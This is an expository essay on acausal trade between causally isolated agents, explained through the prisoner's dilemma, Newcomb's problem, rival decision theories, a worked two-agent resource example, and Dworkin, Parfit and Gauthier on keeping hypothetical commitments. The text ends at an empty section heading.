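# Acausal trade as an imagined bargain between causally isolated agents

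## Choosing when the other side cannot be reached

Acausal trade is a proposed kind of cooperation between agents who cannot contact or affect each other. Each does something the other wants because of what it predicts the other does, without a contract or court. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It assumes that the agents are causally isolated, meaning that at least one cannot influence the other. For example, two civilisations are causally isolated if they are so far apart that no light from one will ever reach the other.

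In ordinary trade, a buyer who never pays gets a bad reputation, a lawsuit, or no further deliveries. Causally isolated agents cannot impose any of these penalties on each other, so it is not obvious what reason either has left to deliver. Decision theorists have argued over a smaller version of this problem for decades.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, while Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one. Both prefer two caps to one, and any cap to none. Each must decide once, without hearing from the other, whether to hand over their cap or keep it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* uses this example to show that a simple exchange has the same structure as the better-known story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to inform on each other. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles with this structure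 at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker contributed the story about prisoners and the name.

Call handing over the cap "cooperating" and keeping it "defecting", and give the outcomes numbers:

| | Bill cooperates | Bill defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose cooperates** | 3 each | Rose 0, Bill 5 |
| **Rose defects** | Rose 5, Bill 0 | 1 each |

If Bill cooperates, Rose gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If Bill defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for her whatever Bill does (game theorists say it dominates), and Bill can reason the same way. So both keep their caps and get 1, when both could have had 3. If they expected to play again, each could punish the other's defection in the next round, but in the one-shot game they play only once.

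An exact duplicate could take Bill's place. *Can you control the past* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes two copies of a deterministic program that receive identical inputs, in places so distant that light from one could not reach the other before both have chosen. Each can send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself. Barring a malfunction, both will make the same choice, which raises the question of whether a copy should still defect by taking the thousand.

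According to causal decision theory (CDT), one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. An agent who follows CDT assigns some probability q to the other side cooperating and holds q fixed while comparing acts, because nothing she does can change it. With the payoffs in the table, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q, so defecting is better by 1 + q whatever q is. Learning that the other player is a duplicate may change q, but it changes q equally for both acts, so defecting still ranks higher. Both duplicates therefore defect and get 1 each. The philosopher David Lewis accepted this result in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), holding that defecting is rational "no matter how much alike the two partners may be".

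Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Under EDT, Rose asks how likely the other player is to cooperate given that she cooperates, and asks again given that she defects. Let p be the probability that the other acts as she does, whichever way she goes. Cooperating brings her 3 with probability p and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 3p. Defecting brings 5 when the other fails to match her and 1 when the other matches, so it is worth 5(1 − p) + p. Cooperation pays when

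3p > 5(1 − p) + p

which comes down to 7p > 5, or p > 5/7, about 71%. An exact duplicate has p = 1 and clears this easily. For a stranger whose choice has nothing to do with hers, p is 1/2, and then EDT and CDT agree that she should defect.

The threshold of 5/7 depends on these payoffs. If T is the payoff to a lone defector, R to each player under mutual cooperation, P to each under mutual defection and S to a lone cooperator, the general condition is p > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P)). In Lewis's version, a player gets a million dollars if the other cooperates and a thousand dollars for defecting. The threshold then falls to .5005, so even a faint resemblance between the players would be enough.

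The two cases need not share one number p, though. Suppose the other player cooperates with probability a if Rose cooperates and with probability b if she defects. Cooperating then has the higher expected payoff for her when 3a > 1 + 4b. Even if he is certain to cooperate when she does (a = 1), she has a reason to cooperate only if b is under one half. If he cooperates whatever she does, then a = b = 1, and under EDT a selfish Rose takes his cap and keeps her own. She has a reason to cooperate only if she thinks her cooperating makes his sufficiently more likely than her defecting would.

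### What a predictor adds

So far p has come from likeness, but it can also come from prediction, as in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick brought into philosophy in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version in which a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box only if she predicted that the chooser would take that box alone. She has since left, and the contents are fixed.

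Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the chooser takes one box. Given that she takes one, there is a 99% probability that the million is there, so she can expect $990,000, compared with $11,000 given that she takes both. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she takes both, because the million is already there or already missing, and the second box adds $1,000 either way.

Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one per prisoner. Each player gets a million if and only if some process that could serve to predict her choice comes out the right way. In the prisoner's dilemma that process is the other player's deliberation, but Lewis also allowed for replicas made of bits in a computer, beads on an abacus or marks on paper. Newcomb's predictor does not have to resemble the chooser, share her tastes or face her predicament for its action to be correlated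 with her choice. This matters for trade because it means that two agents who are quite unlike each other can make correlated decisions, where learning one decision changes the probability of the other, provided that one agent can model the other well enough.

Defenders of CDT have a good argument that a correlation you cannot cause gives you no reason to act. Carlsmith, who credits the framing to the computer scientist Gary Drescher, imagines a friend who can see into the opaque box. Whatever the friend sees, they will tell you that taking both boxes will leave you richer. On this view, one-boxers end up rich only because the predictor pays people to be irrational.

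Against this, Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, imagined a perfectly symmetric universe in which his double copies his every movement. He does not cause the double to throw a stone, but by throwing one himself he can ensure that the double does too. He called this "quasi-causing". In a prisoner's dilemma against such a replica, he thought, the dominance argument goes wrong by treating the two choices as disconnected. Nobody would use that argument if their own movements caused the other player to copy them, even with an 8% error rate, and Leslie saw no reason to treat an equally error-prone replica differently. A defender of CDT will answer that causation is the difference. Carlsmith's complaint is harder to answer. A CDT agent who gives her exact copy a 1% chance of cooperating values her own cooperation at $10,000, even though she knows that she will get a million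 dollars if she cooperates.

The duplicate case seems to favour cooperation strongly, while the arguments in the ordinary Newcomb problem are more evenly balanced. Philosophers remain split on the Newcomb problem. Carlsmith cites a 2009 survey in which 31% favoured taking both boxes and 21% favoured taking one, and in a 2020 survey the figures were 39% and 31%. Fusco (2023) defended causal decision theory (CDT) against a formal challenge from Adam Elga.

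### Two newer theories

Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should choose as if she were determining the output of her decision procedure everywhere it runs. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and a good predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, yet both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, and it makes no sense to plan for their answers to differ. So an agent who follows FDT cooperates with her duplicate and takes one box, as she would under EDT.

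FDT and EDT treat merely statistical links differently. Suppose that a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Under standard EDT, an agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, though some refinements of EDT avoid this result. Under FDT she smokes, as she would under CDT, because the lesion contains no model of her reasoning. The success of FDT agents in Newcomb's problem does not persuade critics. The essay *On Functional Decision Theory* grants that one-boxers usually end up with the million but maintains that they chose irrationally.

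Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the view that an agent should follow the policy that was best before its observations came in. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) set out the approach and applied it to counterfactual mugging, a puzzle Vladimir Nesov had posed a few months earlier, according to the Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, she asks the agent for $100. On tails, she pays the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads. Paying now seems to lose $100 for nothing, and agents who follow CDT or EDT refuse, although they would have seen the value of agreeing to pay before the toss, according to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*. If the predictor never errs, a policy of paying gains $4,950 on average, so an agent following UDT pays.

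An agent who follows CDT and cares only about her own payoff has no reason to cooperate in any of the isolated games above. The case for acausal trade has to draw on one of the other three views.

### From superrationality to acausal trade

The idea starts with an attempt to get real people to cooperate. For his June 1983 *Scientific American* column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985), Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and asked each for a single letter, C or D. Each person's letter counted as their move against all nineteen others, with the payoffs in the table above counted in dollars. Each person would have earned $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

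Hofstadter thought that C was the only rational answer. He argued that if reasoning alone determines the answer, everyone will reach the same one, just as two schoolchildren in different states both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. The only question left is whether all C's or all D's would be better. He called a group of reasoners superrational if they are rational, count on one another to be rational, count on one another to count on it, and so on without end. The argument still holds if the other answers are already in sealed envelopes. A child who corrects 49 to 39 at the last moment changes her opinion of what the other children wrote, even though she can't affect what they wrote.

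Hofstadter's friends disappointed him. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while six cooperated and got $15 each. Of the cooperators whose reasons he printed, one had flipped a coin and another did not want a magazine to record him as a defector. Hofstadter's argument concerns ideal reasoners who all know that the others are ideal, so this result does not refute it. But the result suggests that being bright and facing the same choice are not enough to make people choose alike for Hofstadter's reasons.

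Drescher made the argument part of a general account of choice. *Good and Real* (Drescher, 2006) examines how there can be genuine choices in a mechanical, even deterministic, universe, and treats the prisoner's dilemma as arguably reducible to Newcomb's problem. In a talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (Drescher, 2009), he explained the core of the argument with an example. In a deterministic universe, the state of the world a billion years ago either was or was not such that his right hand would be up now. If he would like it to have been such a state, he need only raise his hand. Raising it doesn't change the past, but he concluded that it can make sense to act for the sake of things one's action cannot cause.

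Drescher also argued that the person a player helps need not be the person who helps that player, as long as the player's choice mirrors the benefactor's. He acknowledged that the argument assumes perfectly rational players who know each other to be so, and that he knew of no satisfactory treatment for people whose rationality is more limited.

*Acausal trade* (Fox, 2012) is the reference article for the phrase. It is dated 12 March 2012 and appeared on the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision theory. LessWrong's editors later credited most of the work to Fox and listed eight other contributors. When they republished the text, one reader called it confusing and wrong in various details. The entry was written by enthusiasts and does not prove that such trade works.

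Hofstadter's players had to reason alike, and Drescher's had to be identical or at least similar. In the LessWrong entry, the agents can differ in how they are built and in what they want. Neither needs direct evidence that the other exists, only a probability that it does. Their cooperation depends on prediction instead of similarity. Each agent is both the chooser and the predictor in Newcomb's problem, and each cooperates because the other can foresee whether it will.

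Allowing the agents to differ makes the idea more useful as an account of trade. Rose and Bill gain from a swap because they want different caps, and an exact duplicate of Rose would want the same one she does. It also makes the idea much harder to defend. An agent can infer a duplicate's choice from its own, but it has to work out what a stranger wants, what the stranger will choose, and whether the stranger exists at all. Hofstadter could also take for granted what cooperation meant because his letter listed the two options, whereas agents who never meet have no such list. Can they have a reason to serve each other's aims?

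## The imagined bargain, step by step

Advocates of acausal trade think that they can, if each agent works out the deal the two would have struck had they been able to meet. The clearest short statement of the procedure is a comment on the LessWrong forum, not a paper. The commenter was answering someone who wondered whether minds in separate universes could communicate by simulating each other. The commenter thought that impossible, but saw no such problem for trade, which needs no messages. An agent can go through four steps:

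1. Picture a deal that it would want with agents it cannot reach.
2. Work out what commitments those agents would have required of it.
3. Argue that they could have foreseen the same deal and the same commitments.
4. Act on the commitments that both sides would have made.

The exchange in step 1 is the imagined deal. The promises in step 4 are hypothetical commitments, because nobody made them and the agent only concludes that both sides would have.

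### Two agents and two resources

Fox illustrates the trade with two agents, T and S. T values time and S values space, and either may end up where the resource the other values is abundant. Fox gives no figures, but invented ones make the example easier to follow.

Suppose agent T wants very long calculations to run, agent S wants vast archives to exist, and neither cares where this happens. Each controls one region and cannot influence the other's. Each region is equally likely to be rich in time or rich in space, independently of the other. An agent whose region suits its goal can produce 10 units of what it values. An agent in the wrong kind of region can produce either 2 units of what it values or 10 units of what the other agent values.

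The imagined deal is that an agent in the wrong kind of region uses all of it for the other's aim. Four cases are equally likely:

| | T, no deal | T, deal | S, no deal | S, deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both well placed | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Only T well placed | 10 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Only S well placed | 2 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Both badly placed | 2 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| **Average** | **6** | **10** | **6** | **10** |

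Each agent averages 6 units without the deal and 10 with it, because a region held by the wrong agent now yields 10 units instead of 2. T can still lose, though it will never find out whether it did. In one case out of four, it gives up its 2 units and gets nothing back because S was well placed and had no time-rich region to offer.

Both agents are also tempted to cheat. If S keeps to the deal and T does not, T averages 11 and S averages 5. If neither keeps to it, both are back at 6. So whatever S does, T does better by 1 unit if it uses its region for itself, and the same is true of S. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Rose and Bill faced with their caps.

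Fox presents T's problem as choosing, from all possible computer programs and with unlimited computing power, the one that would produce the most of what T values. If S's program is fixed and takes no account of T's, the best program for T is one that cheats. Fox concludes that the trade will occur if each agent finds that the best outcome is one in which the other has the "trading" feature. This condition is demanding, because it holds only when S's program would deliver to a T that delivers but not to a T that cheats.

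### What T has to assume

Written out as premises, from T's side, the four steps look like this:

1. An agent S may exist, and both T and S would gain from the deal.
2. S would have agreed only if T had promised to fill a space-rich region with archives, and T can work this out.
3. S works out the same deal, including the promise that T would have asked for.
4. S is able to do its part, and does it if T would do T's part but not otherwise.

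If all four are true, T has a reason to fill its space-rich region with archives.

Under Premise 1, S only has to be likely enough to exist, but it must want something that T is sometimes in a good position to make. A second agent who also valued time would be no use to T as a partner, just as a duplicate of Rose who wanted the same cap would be no use to Rose.

For premise 2, T needs to know S's values in more detail and think about them as a negotiator would. S would not have accepted a promise to build archives when convenient. S also could not have let T wait for evidence that S had delivered, because no such evidence will ever arrive. T would have had to promise the whole region without knowing whether S had been lucky, and to use it in a way that S would value. In Fox's example, T does this by running S's own program in the space-rich region. T then needs to know what S's program is,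 but doesn't need to understand archives.

Premise 3 is about reasoning. The LessWrong commenter argues that the other beings *could* have had enough foresight to imagine the same commitments, then assumes that they *would* have made them. But many agents clever enough to think of a deal with T might never think of it, or might think of a different deal. Fox accepts a related limit, which is that neither agent will cooperate if one is foolish enough to defect and the other is clever enough to predict this.

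Premise 4 covers S's ability to deliver. Suppose S's region were a tenth of the size, so that S could provide T with at most 1 unit. The deal would then cost T 1 unit on average and bring in half a unit, so T would refuse. Fox concludes that the two sides must be close enough in power for the weaker to do something worthwhile for the stronger. This is a little too strict, because the terms can change. If T promised only a quarter of its region, the deal would cost it a quarter of a unit on average and still bring in half a unit. S would gain as well. A difference in size rules out an equal swap, but other deals may still be possible, and the agents then have to settle on one.

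The rest of premise 4, that S delivers only if T would, decides whether T has any selfish reason to take part. As in Rose's case, let a be the probability that the other side cooperates if T would, and b the probability that it cooperates even if T would not. Both now also depend on whether S exists. S is badly placed half the time, so its cooperation is worth 5 units to T on average. T can therefore expect

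5 + 5a if it keeps to the deal, and 6 + 5b if it does not.

Keeping to it is better when a − b is more than 0.2.

That bar is harder to meet than it may sound, because a has to cover several uncertainties at once. Say T gives an 80% chance that a suitable S exists, a 70% chance that such an S would arrive at this deal, and a 90% chance that it would then do its part if T would. Multiplying these gives an a of about 0.5. If S would never deliver to a cheat, b is zero, and T expects about 7.5 units with the deal against 6 without. If T instead gave each of the three a 50% chance, a would be 0.125. T would then expect only about 5.6 units from the deal and should use its region for itself. S has to make the same estimates about T.

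These averages are taken before T knows which region it is in. Once T finds itself in a space-rich region, keeping the deal means giving up 2 units for certain, which is worthwhile only if a exceeds b by more than 0.4. So with a at 0.3 and b at zero, T would have wanted the deal in advance (6.5 units against 6) but would regret it after learning its region (1.5 against 2). T would still keep the deal under updateless decision theory (UDT), which requires following the policy that was best beforehand, but would back out under evidential decision theory (EDT).

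### Prediction and commitment

Fox describes acausal trade mainly in terms of prediction, with each agent expecting the other to foresee its choice and match it. Fox adds that one can also describe the trade in terms of commitment, or precommitment, where both agents commit to cooperate and each has reason to think the other is committing too. As worded, the two descriptions are not equivalent, though Fox treats them as describing the same thing.

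Suppose S resolves on its first day to run calculations in any time-rich region it is given, whatever anyone else does. T makes a matching resolution about archives. Each has good reason to think the other has done this, perhaps because agents of their kind usually do. This case fits the description in terms of commitment, but S and T have only exchanged gifts. S would have delivered whatever T did, so a and b are equal, and T averages 10 units when it could have had 11 by cheating. The description in terms of prediction excludes this case, because it requires that if T had cheated, S would have foreseen it and kept its own region.

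Prediction is not enough by itself either. If S foresees that T will deliver, S knows that it can average 11 units by cheating, so the prediction gives it no reason to deliver in return. Fox's description avoids this problem by assuming that each agent responds in kind. A commitment would explain why S does so, since S would have bound itself to deliver to those who would deliver to it.

So the two descriptions coincide when each agent's commitment is conditional on the other's and each can foresee whether the other will meet the condition. Even then, two agents who have each promised only "I will if you will" could both cheat without breaking their word, so they need some further reason to expect that both will deliver. The four-step account combines the two descriptions, with commitments in steps 2 and 4 and foresight in step 3, so it has the difficulties of both.

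### Gifts, similar minds and contracts

In a trade, unlike an exchange of presents, each side acts only because the other would. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (Nguyen and Aldred, 2024) sums up acausal trade as "I do this thing for you if you do this other thing for me."

An altruist would fill the space-rich region with archives simply because S wants them. T would do this if it valued a unit for S at more than a fifth of a unit for itself, because 10 units for S would then outweigh its own 2. An altruistic T would not need to know anything about S's conduct. The two motives would lead T to act differently if it learned that S was certain to cheat, since an altruist would keep building archives and a trader would stop.

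This kind of altruism can even prevent trade, since a selfish S that foresees it will give nothing in return. T may be content with that outcome if it is generous enough.

Nguyen and Aldred also distinguish acausal trade from evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), earlier called multiverse-wide superrationality. ECL is cooperation with distant agents based on similarity of reasoning. An agent who cooperates in this way treats its own choice as evidence that others who reason as it does are more likely to choose the same. Nobody has to respond to an offer, and, as in Drescher's argument, an agent need not receive help from the one it helped. In Nguyen and Aldred's example, Alice's decision influences Bob's (without causing it), Bob's influences Charlie's, and Charlie's influences Alice's. They think Alice should help Charlie. If everyone helps the person whose decision influences theirs,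 Bob will help Alice, and by taking part she makes it more likely that he does. In a trade between T and S, by contrast, each gives to the agent it hopes to receive from.

In an ordinary trade, the buyer and seller first find out what each other wants, and at the end each checks whether the other has delivered. *Who's afraid of acausal trades* (edgecase64, 2026) calls these stages initiation and verification, and argues that a trade can happen without either. In one of its examples, a student of history finds evidence of an old civilisation that cared about having apples in particular places and would donate to charity in return. The student knows of nothing that destroyed this civilisation, and reasons that a descendant probably exists who would send fifty dollars to a good cause if an apple were in the right spot, so the student puts one there.

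A reader of the essay replied that this story still involves some causation, since the descendant will presumably look for the apple, and its presence will cause the donation. In a fully acausal version, the descendant donates only because it expects the student to have placed an apple. The reader asked why the student shouldn't then keep the apple, since the donation will come anyway, and answered that the descendant's expectation must somehow depend on what the student actually does. For T and S, this means that a must be larger than b.

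Another reader thought that initiation and verification were irrelevant. On this view, a trade requires that one party's action causes the other to reciprocate, and that neither would have acted alone. By that definition, acausal trade is a contradiction in terms. Without the causal requirement, though, the definition fits T and S well. No definition of "trade" will settle the remaining disagreement, which is about whether each delivery can depend on the other when neither affects the other.

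Contracts and courts make the dependence easy to arrange. If a court fined an agent more than 2 units for keeping a region it had promised, cheating would be unprofitable, and even agents who follow causal decision theory (CDT) would keep to the deal. Fox points out that one can analyse ordinary trade in the same way as acausal trade, by asking which program would do best across all the environments an agent might face, including ones where others have made threats and promises.

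### Caring about places beyond reach

Nothing S makes will ever reach T, so when S fills a time-rich region with calculations, T can't read the results or even check that the calculations are running. The deal is therefore worth something to T only if T wants calculations to run in places it will never see. If T cared only about its own region, it would average 5 units with the deal and 6 without it.

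Writers on ECL have to assume something similar. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) makes its argument conditional on our caring about what happens in civilisations elsewhere in the multiverse. Finnveden's *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) makes the stronger assumption of "universe-wide values". Someone has such values if their impact beyond the part of the universe that light can connect them with would outweigh everything else in their decisions, provided that impact could be large enough.

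Whether we can help a partner also depends on what the partner wants. Nguyen and Aldred note that we cannot help distant agents who want to have ice cream themselves, but we could help agents who want lots of green triangles in our part of the universe because they find that funny.

Fox argues that people care about things beyond their reach all the time, though some people object that nobody really can. People care about suffering in faraway countries, wish that people long dead had not suffered, and feel upset at the reported destruction of an ancient artefact that may never have existed. Donors can help people in faraway countries, so the first example shows only that distance doesn't stop people from caring. Nobody can help the dead, so that example is closer to T's situation. But wishing that something had not happened requires no sacrifice, and T has to care enough to give up 2 units.

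A better example comes from the discussion under *Help me understand how do multiverse acausal trades work* (Ebtekar, 2025). People could send a spaceship past the event horizon of a black hole, from which no signal can return, and still care what happened on board afterwards. They would presumably buy supplies for the crew, knowing that they would never hear whether the supplies helped. The senders affect the ship before it crosses, so it is not causally isolated from them as T and S are from each other. But the senders care how the crew fares, and it would be strange if they stopped caring once they could load nothing more.

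*Who's afraid of acausal trades* makes the same point by asking why a thing that mattered would cease to matter if someone moved it a light year to the left. One reader replied, "because then it wouldn't exist, of course!" That reply confuses being out of reach with not being real. It is stronger against some of the grander versions of acausal trade. Ebtekar asked about a multiverse containing every mathematically possible universe, and one person who answered doubted that such universes exist in any sense that would make trading with them desirable. The same person was willing to treat places beyond the reach of light as real, and objected only that we know too little about what is in them.

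Ebtekar's own worry was that natural selection does not favour agents who trade acausally. A T that trades produces 5 units on average in its own region, while a T that keeps everything produces 6, and the units that S produces elsewhere do not help T's descendants compete at home. A participant in the discussion compared this to a thought experiment by Samuel Alexander, in which Earth has a one-way portal to Paradise. Most people might walk through at first, but those who leave have no more children on Earth. After enough generations, the people who remain would fear the portal as they fear death, even with Paradise in plain view.

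This is a reason to expect fewer agents like T, and it would lower T's estimate of the chance that a suitable partner exists. It does not show that such caring is impossible or mistaken. Other participants doubted that selection would much affect a civilisation able to rearrange stars. If T has no rivals in its own region, nobody can take advantage of it for giving up 1 unit in 6.

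## Why keep a commitment that was only imagined

Suppose T cares about calculations it will never see and has worked out what S would have asked of it. T now finds that its region is rich in space. It can fill the region with archives, as it would have promised to do, or run 2 units of calculations for itself. But T never promised anyone anything, so why should it matter what it would have promised?

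### Dworkin's objection

The same question comes up in political philosophy. John Rawls asked which principles of justice people would agree on if they temporarily did not know their own talents, tastes and ambitions, and he treated this hypothetical agreement as support for those principles. Ronald Dworkin objected in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all".

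Dworkin imagines two people who discover, in the middle of a poker hand, that the deck is one card short. One suggests throwing the hand in. The other refuses because he knows he is about to win. He would certainly have agreed if someone had suggested it before the game, but Dworkin thinks this imaginary agreement adds nothing. Mentioning it is a way of pointing out that throwing the hand in is fair and sensible, and that argument has to succeed by itself.

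Often there is no argument for holding people to a deal they would have made but didn't. Someone who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, and who learns on Tuesday that it is valuable, does not have to sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Selling was in her antecedent interest, meaning her interest given what she knew on Monday, but she now knows more. Dworkin allows that hypothetical consent sometimes matters, as when a doctor gives blood to an unconscious man who would have agreed to it. His hypothetical consent shows what he wanted at the time and in the circumstances in which the doctor acted.

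T is more like the owner of the painting than like the patient. If S has only a 30% chance of reciprocating, T would have wanted the deal in advance but regrets it once it knows which region it is in. Dworkin's objection shows that T cannot settle the matter by saying "I would have promised".

However, Dworkin was asking whether it is fair to enforce terms against people who never accepted them. Nobody can enforce anything against T, which is only trying to work out what would serve its own aims. Dworkin also accepts that the reasons someone would have had for agreeing may be good reasons in their own right.

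Even a real promise would not help T and S much. Suppose they had met, signed a contract and then parted for good. A person with a conscience might keep her word, but T wants only calculations and S wants only archives, so each would be as tempted to cheat as if they had never met. T therefore needs a reason to deliver that does not depend on having signed a contract.

### Being an agent who pays later

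*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes a man whose car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He promises the only other driver, a stranger, a large reward if she drives him home, where he keeps his money. But he never does what he believes will be worse for him, and he cannot lie convincingly. Paying once he is home would only make him worse off, so he knows he would not pay. The stranger can tell, so she leaves him in the desert for the night. He cannot solve this by deciding to keep his promise, because he cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do.

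Decision theorists call this case Parfit's hitchhiker. Suppose the reward is $1,000, being left behind is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the stranger judges correctly 99% of the time whether a traveller will pay. A traveller who would pay loses $10,990 on average, mostly because of the 1% chance that the stranger misjudges him. One who would not pay loses $990,000 on average. At these stakes, a traveller who would pay does better even if the stranger is right only slightly more than half the time.

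The man's promise is real, but he gets the lift only if he would pay and the stranger can tell. If she could tell from his face, he would not have to say anything. So he benefits from being someone who would pay later, whether or not he has promised to. T would benefit in the same way from being an agent that S could rely on, provided that S could somehow tell.

Parfit thought that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and still irrational to act on it, so he did not conclude that the man should pay once he is home. In one of his examples, two men share a desert island, and one of them always carries out his threats. He has a bomb that would destroy the island, and uses it to make the other his slave. The slave sensibly turns himself into someone who visibly ignores threats, which leaves his master with no reason to threaten him. Then the master forgets about the change and threatens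 to set off the bomb unless the slave brings him a coconut. The slave refuses, knowing what will happen, and both men die.

Parfit thought that the slave was right to change himself but that his refusal was still irrational. If Parfit is right, we can't argue that keeping a deal is rational merely because it is useful to be the kind of agent who keeps deals.

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

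David Gauthier argues in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), as MacIntosh outlines in *Two Gauthiers?*, that it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards others who share it, because this brings the highest utility one can in practice get from dealing with them. His argument depends on the step that Parfit rejects, which is that once someone has the disposition, it is rational to act on it.

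Gauthier calls a person with this disposition a constrained maximiser. She does her part in a joint plan if the plan is roughly fair, if everyone following it would be better for her than everyone acting alone, and if she expects to gain from it given what the others are likely to do. Otherwise she does what is best for herself. She therefore cooperates with other constrained maximisers and defects against people she expects to defect. She also keeps her side of the bargain when the other person has already delivered, which someone following evidential decision theory (EDT) would not do.

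Gauthier does not assume that people can see straight through each other. They only have to be translucent, so that others can detect their dispositions better than by guessing. How much better depends on the company. Take the payoffs from Rose and Bill's game, and suppose that two constrained maximisers recognise each other 80% of the time, while an ordinary maximiser fools a constrained one 20% of the time. If half the population is constrained, a constrained maximiser averages 1.7 and an ordinary one 1.4. If only one person in ten is constrained, the averages are 0.98 and 1.08, and it is better to be ordinary. In general, let p be the chance of mutual recognition, q the chance of being fooled, and r the constrained share of the population. Constraint pays when

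p/q > (1 + 3r) / 2r

so the fewer constrained maximisers there are, the better they must be at recognising one another.

This calculation treats r as given. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's reasoning may work only for a single newcomer to a population of people who follow simple rules rather than choosing rationally. If everyone is choosing a disposition at once, nobody can take the number of cooperators for granted. T and S are in that position, because each has to choose a disposition while the other does the same.

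Both arguments rely on a partner who can detect something about the agent. The stranger in the desert can watch the agent's face for a blush, and Gauthier's people live among each other. S and T are causally isolated, so S would have to work out T's disposition without observing T.

### Keeping the deal as evidence

Under EDT, T can keep the deal because doing so is evidence that S keeps it too. This reply does not rest on the value of a disposition, so Parfit's island is not an objection to it. It also does not require S to detect anything, since two agents who reason alike may choose alike without knowing anything about each other.

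Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, works this out for agents who cannot communicate or enforce an agreement. The usual solution in game theory is a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is best for her while the others' choices stay fixed. Treutlein instead uses the dependency equilibrium, which Wolfgang Spohn proposed in 2007. It is a shared belief about what everyone will do, under which each player's choice has the highest expected payoff given that she makes it. Suppose Rose and Bill are both almost sure that they will both cooperate, allow a vanishingly small chance that they will both defect, and rule out that one will cooperate while the other defects. Rose then expects 3 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects, so cooperating is best for her.

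Treutlein proves that if the players' choices are independent, a dependency equilibrium is just a Nash equilibrium, so Rose and Bill defect. The case for cooperation therefore depends entirely on the correlation between their choices. Treutlein also shows that any outcome that is better than a Nash equilibrium for some players and worse for none is a dependency equilibrium. Keeping the deal is therefore consistent with good evidential reasoning, but so are many other deals and mutual defection. T still has to find out which belief about S is justified.

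Isolation helps T keep its commitment. Parfit's traveller has no evidential reason to pay once he is home, because he already knows that the stranger drove him. But T will never learn whether S delivered, so T's choice can remain evidence about S until T acts.

### Cheating at the last moment

T might plan to keep the deal for as long as S could be predicting it, and then back out. Advocates of acausal trade answer that S predicts what T finally does, not what T intends halfway through. A good enough prediction includes the change of mind, so S will treat a T that plans to back out as a cheat. The stranded traveller had the same problem when he tried to decide to pay without being someone who would pay.

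This is a good answer to anyone who hopes to surprise S. But someone who follows causal decision theory (CDT) thinks T should cheat because nothing T does can now change S's prediction. She can accept that S is an excellent predictor, expect that S has therefore delivered nothing, and still think T should cheat.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz takes this side in a related dispute. He thinks it rational to take both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem where both are transparent, and he rejects Yudkowsky and Soares's idea that we should judge a pattern of behaviour's rationality by how good it is for the agent. T has a slightly better case for keeping its commitment than someone has for leaving a visible $1,000 behind, since T cannot see what S has done and never knows its total payoff. But for a defender of CDT, what T can see makes no difference, and the reply about prediction does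 not show that cheating is a mistake just because cheats do badly.

### Predictions that are only statistical

Even an unreliable prediction can give T enough reason not to cheat at the last minute. Suppose that a suitable S certainly exists, that it delivers exactly when it predicts that T will, and that it is right 80% of the time whatever T does. S then delivers with probability 0.8 if T keeps the deal and 0.2 if T cheats. The difference of 0.6 exceeds both the 0.2 that T needs before it knows its region and the 0.4 that it needs afterwards. S would have to be right more than 60% of the time in the first case and more than 70% in the second. If T gives S only a 50% chance of existing, those thresholds rise to 70% and 90%.

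But S might be right 80% of the time for another reason. If four in five agents of T's kind keep their deals, S can be right that often by predicting that all of them will. T could then cheat and lose nothing, because S would have delivered anyway. T needs to know how much S's prediction would differ between a T that keeps the deal and a T that cheats, which can't be worked out from S's overall success rate. Under functional decision theory (FDT), T would cheat here, because S's forecast doesn't model T's reasoning.

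Under EDT, whether T keeps the deal depends on how much it knows about agents like itself. Suppose S knows what share of agents like T keep their deals, and delivers with that probability. If T initially considers every value of that share equally likely, keeping the deal raises its estimate of the share from 1/2 to 2/3, and cheating lowers it to 1/3. That difference of 1/3 is enough for T to keep the deal if it decides before learning which region it is in, but not if it decides afterward.

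The gap shrinks as T learns how others of its kind behaved, and is 1/(n + 3) once T has observed n of them. After two observations it is 0.2, and T no longer has any reason to keep the deal. So the reply to the cheating objection mostly fails when S forecasts from group statistics, but works when S's forecast, however rough, tracks T's own reasoning.

### What would have been best in advance

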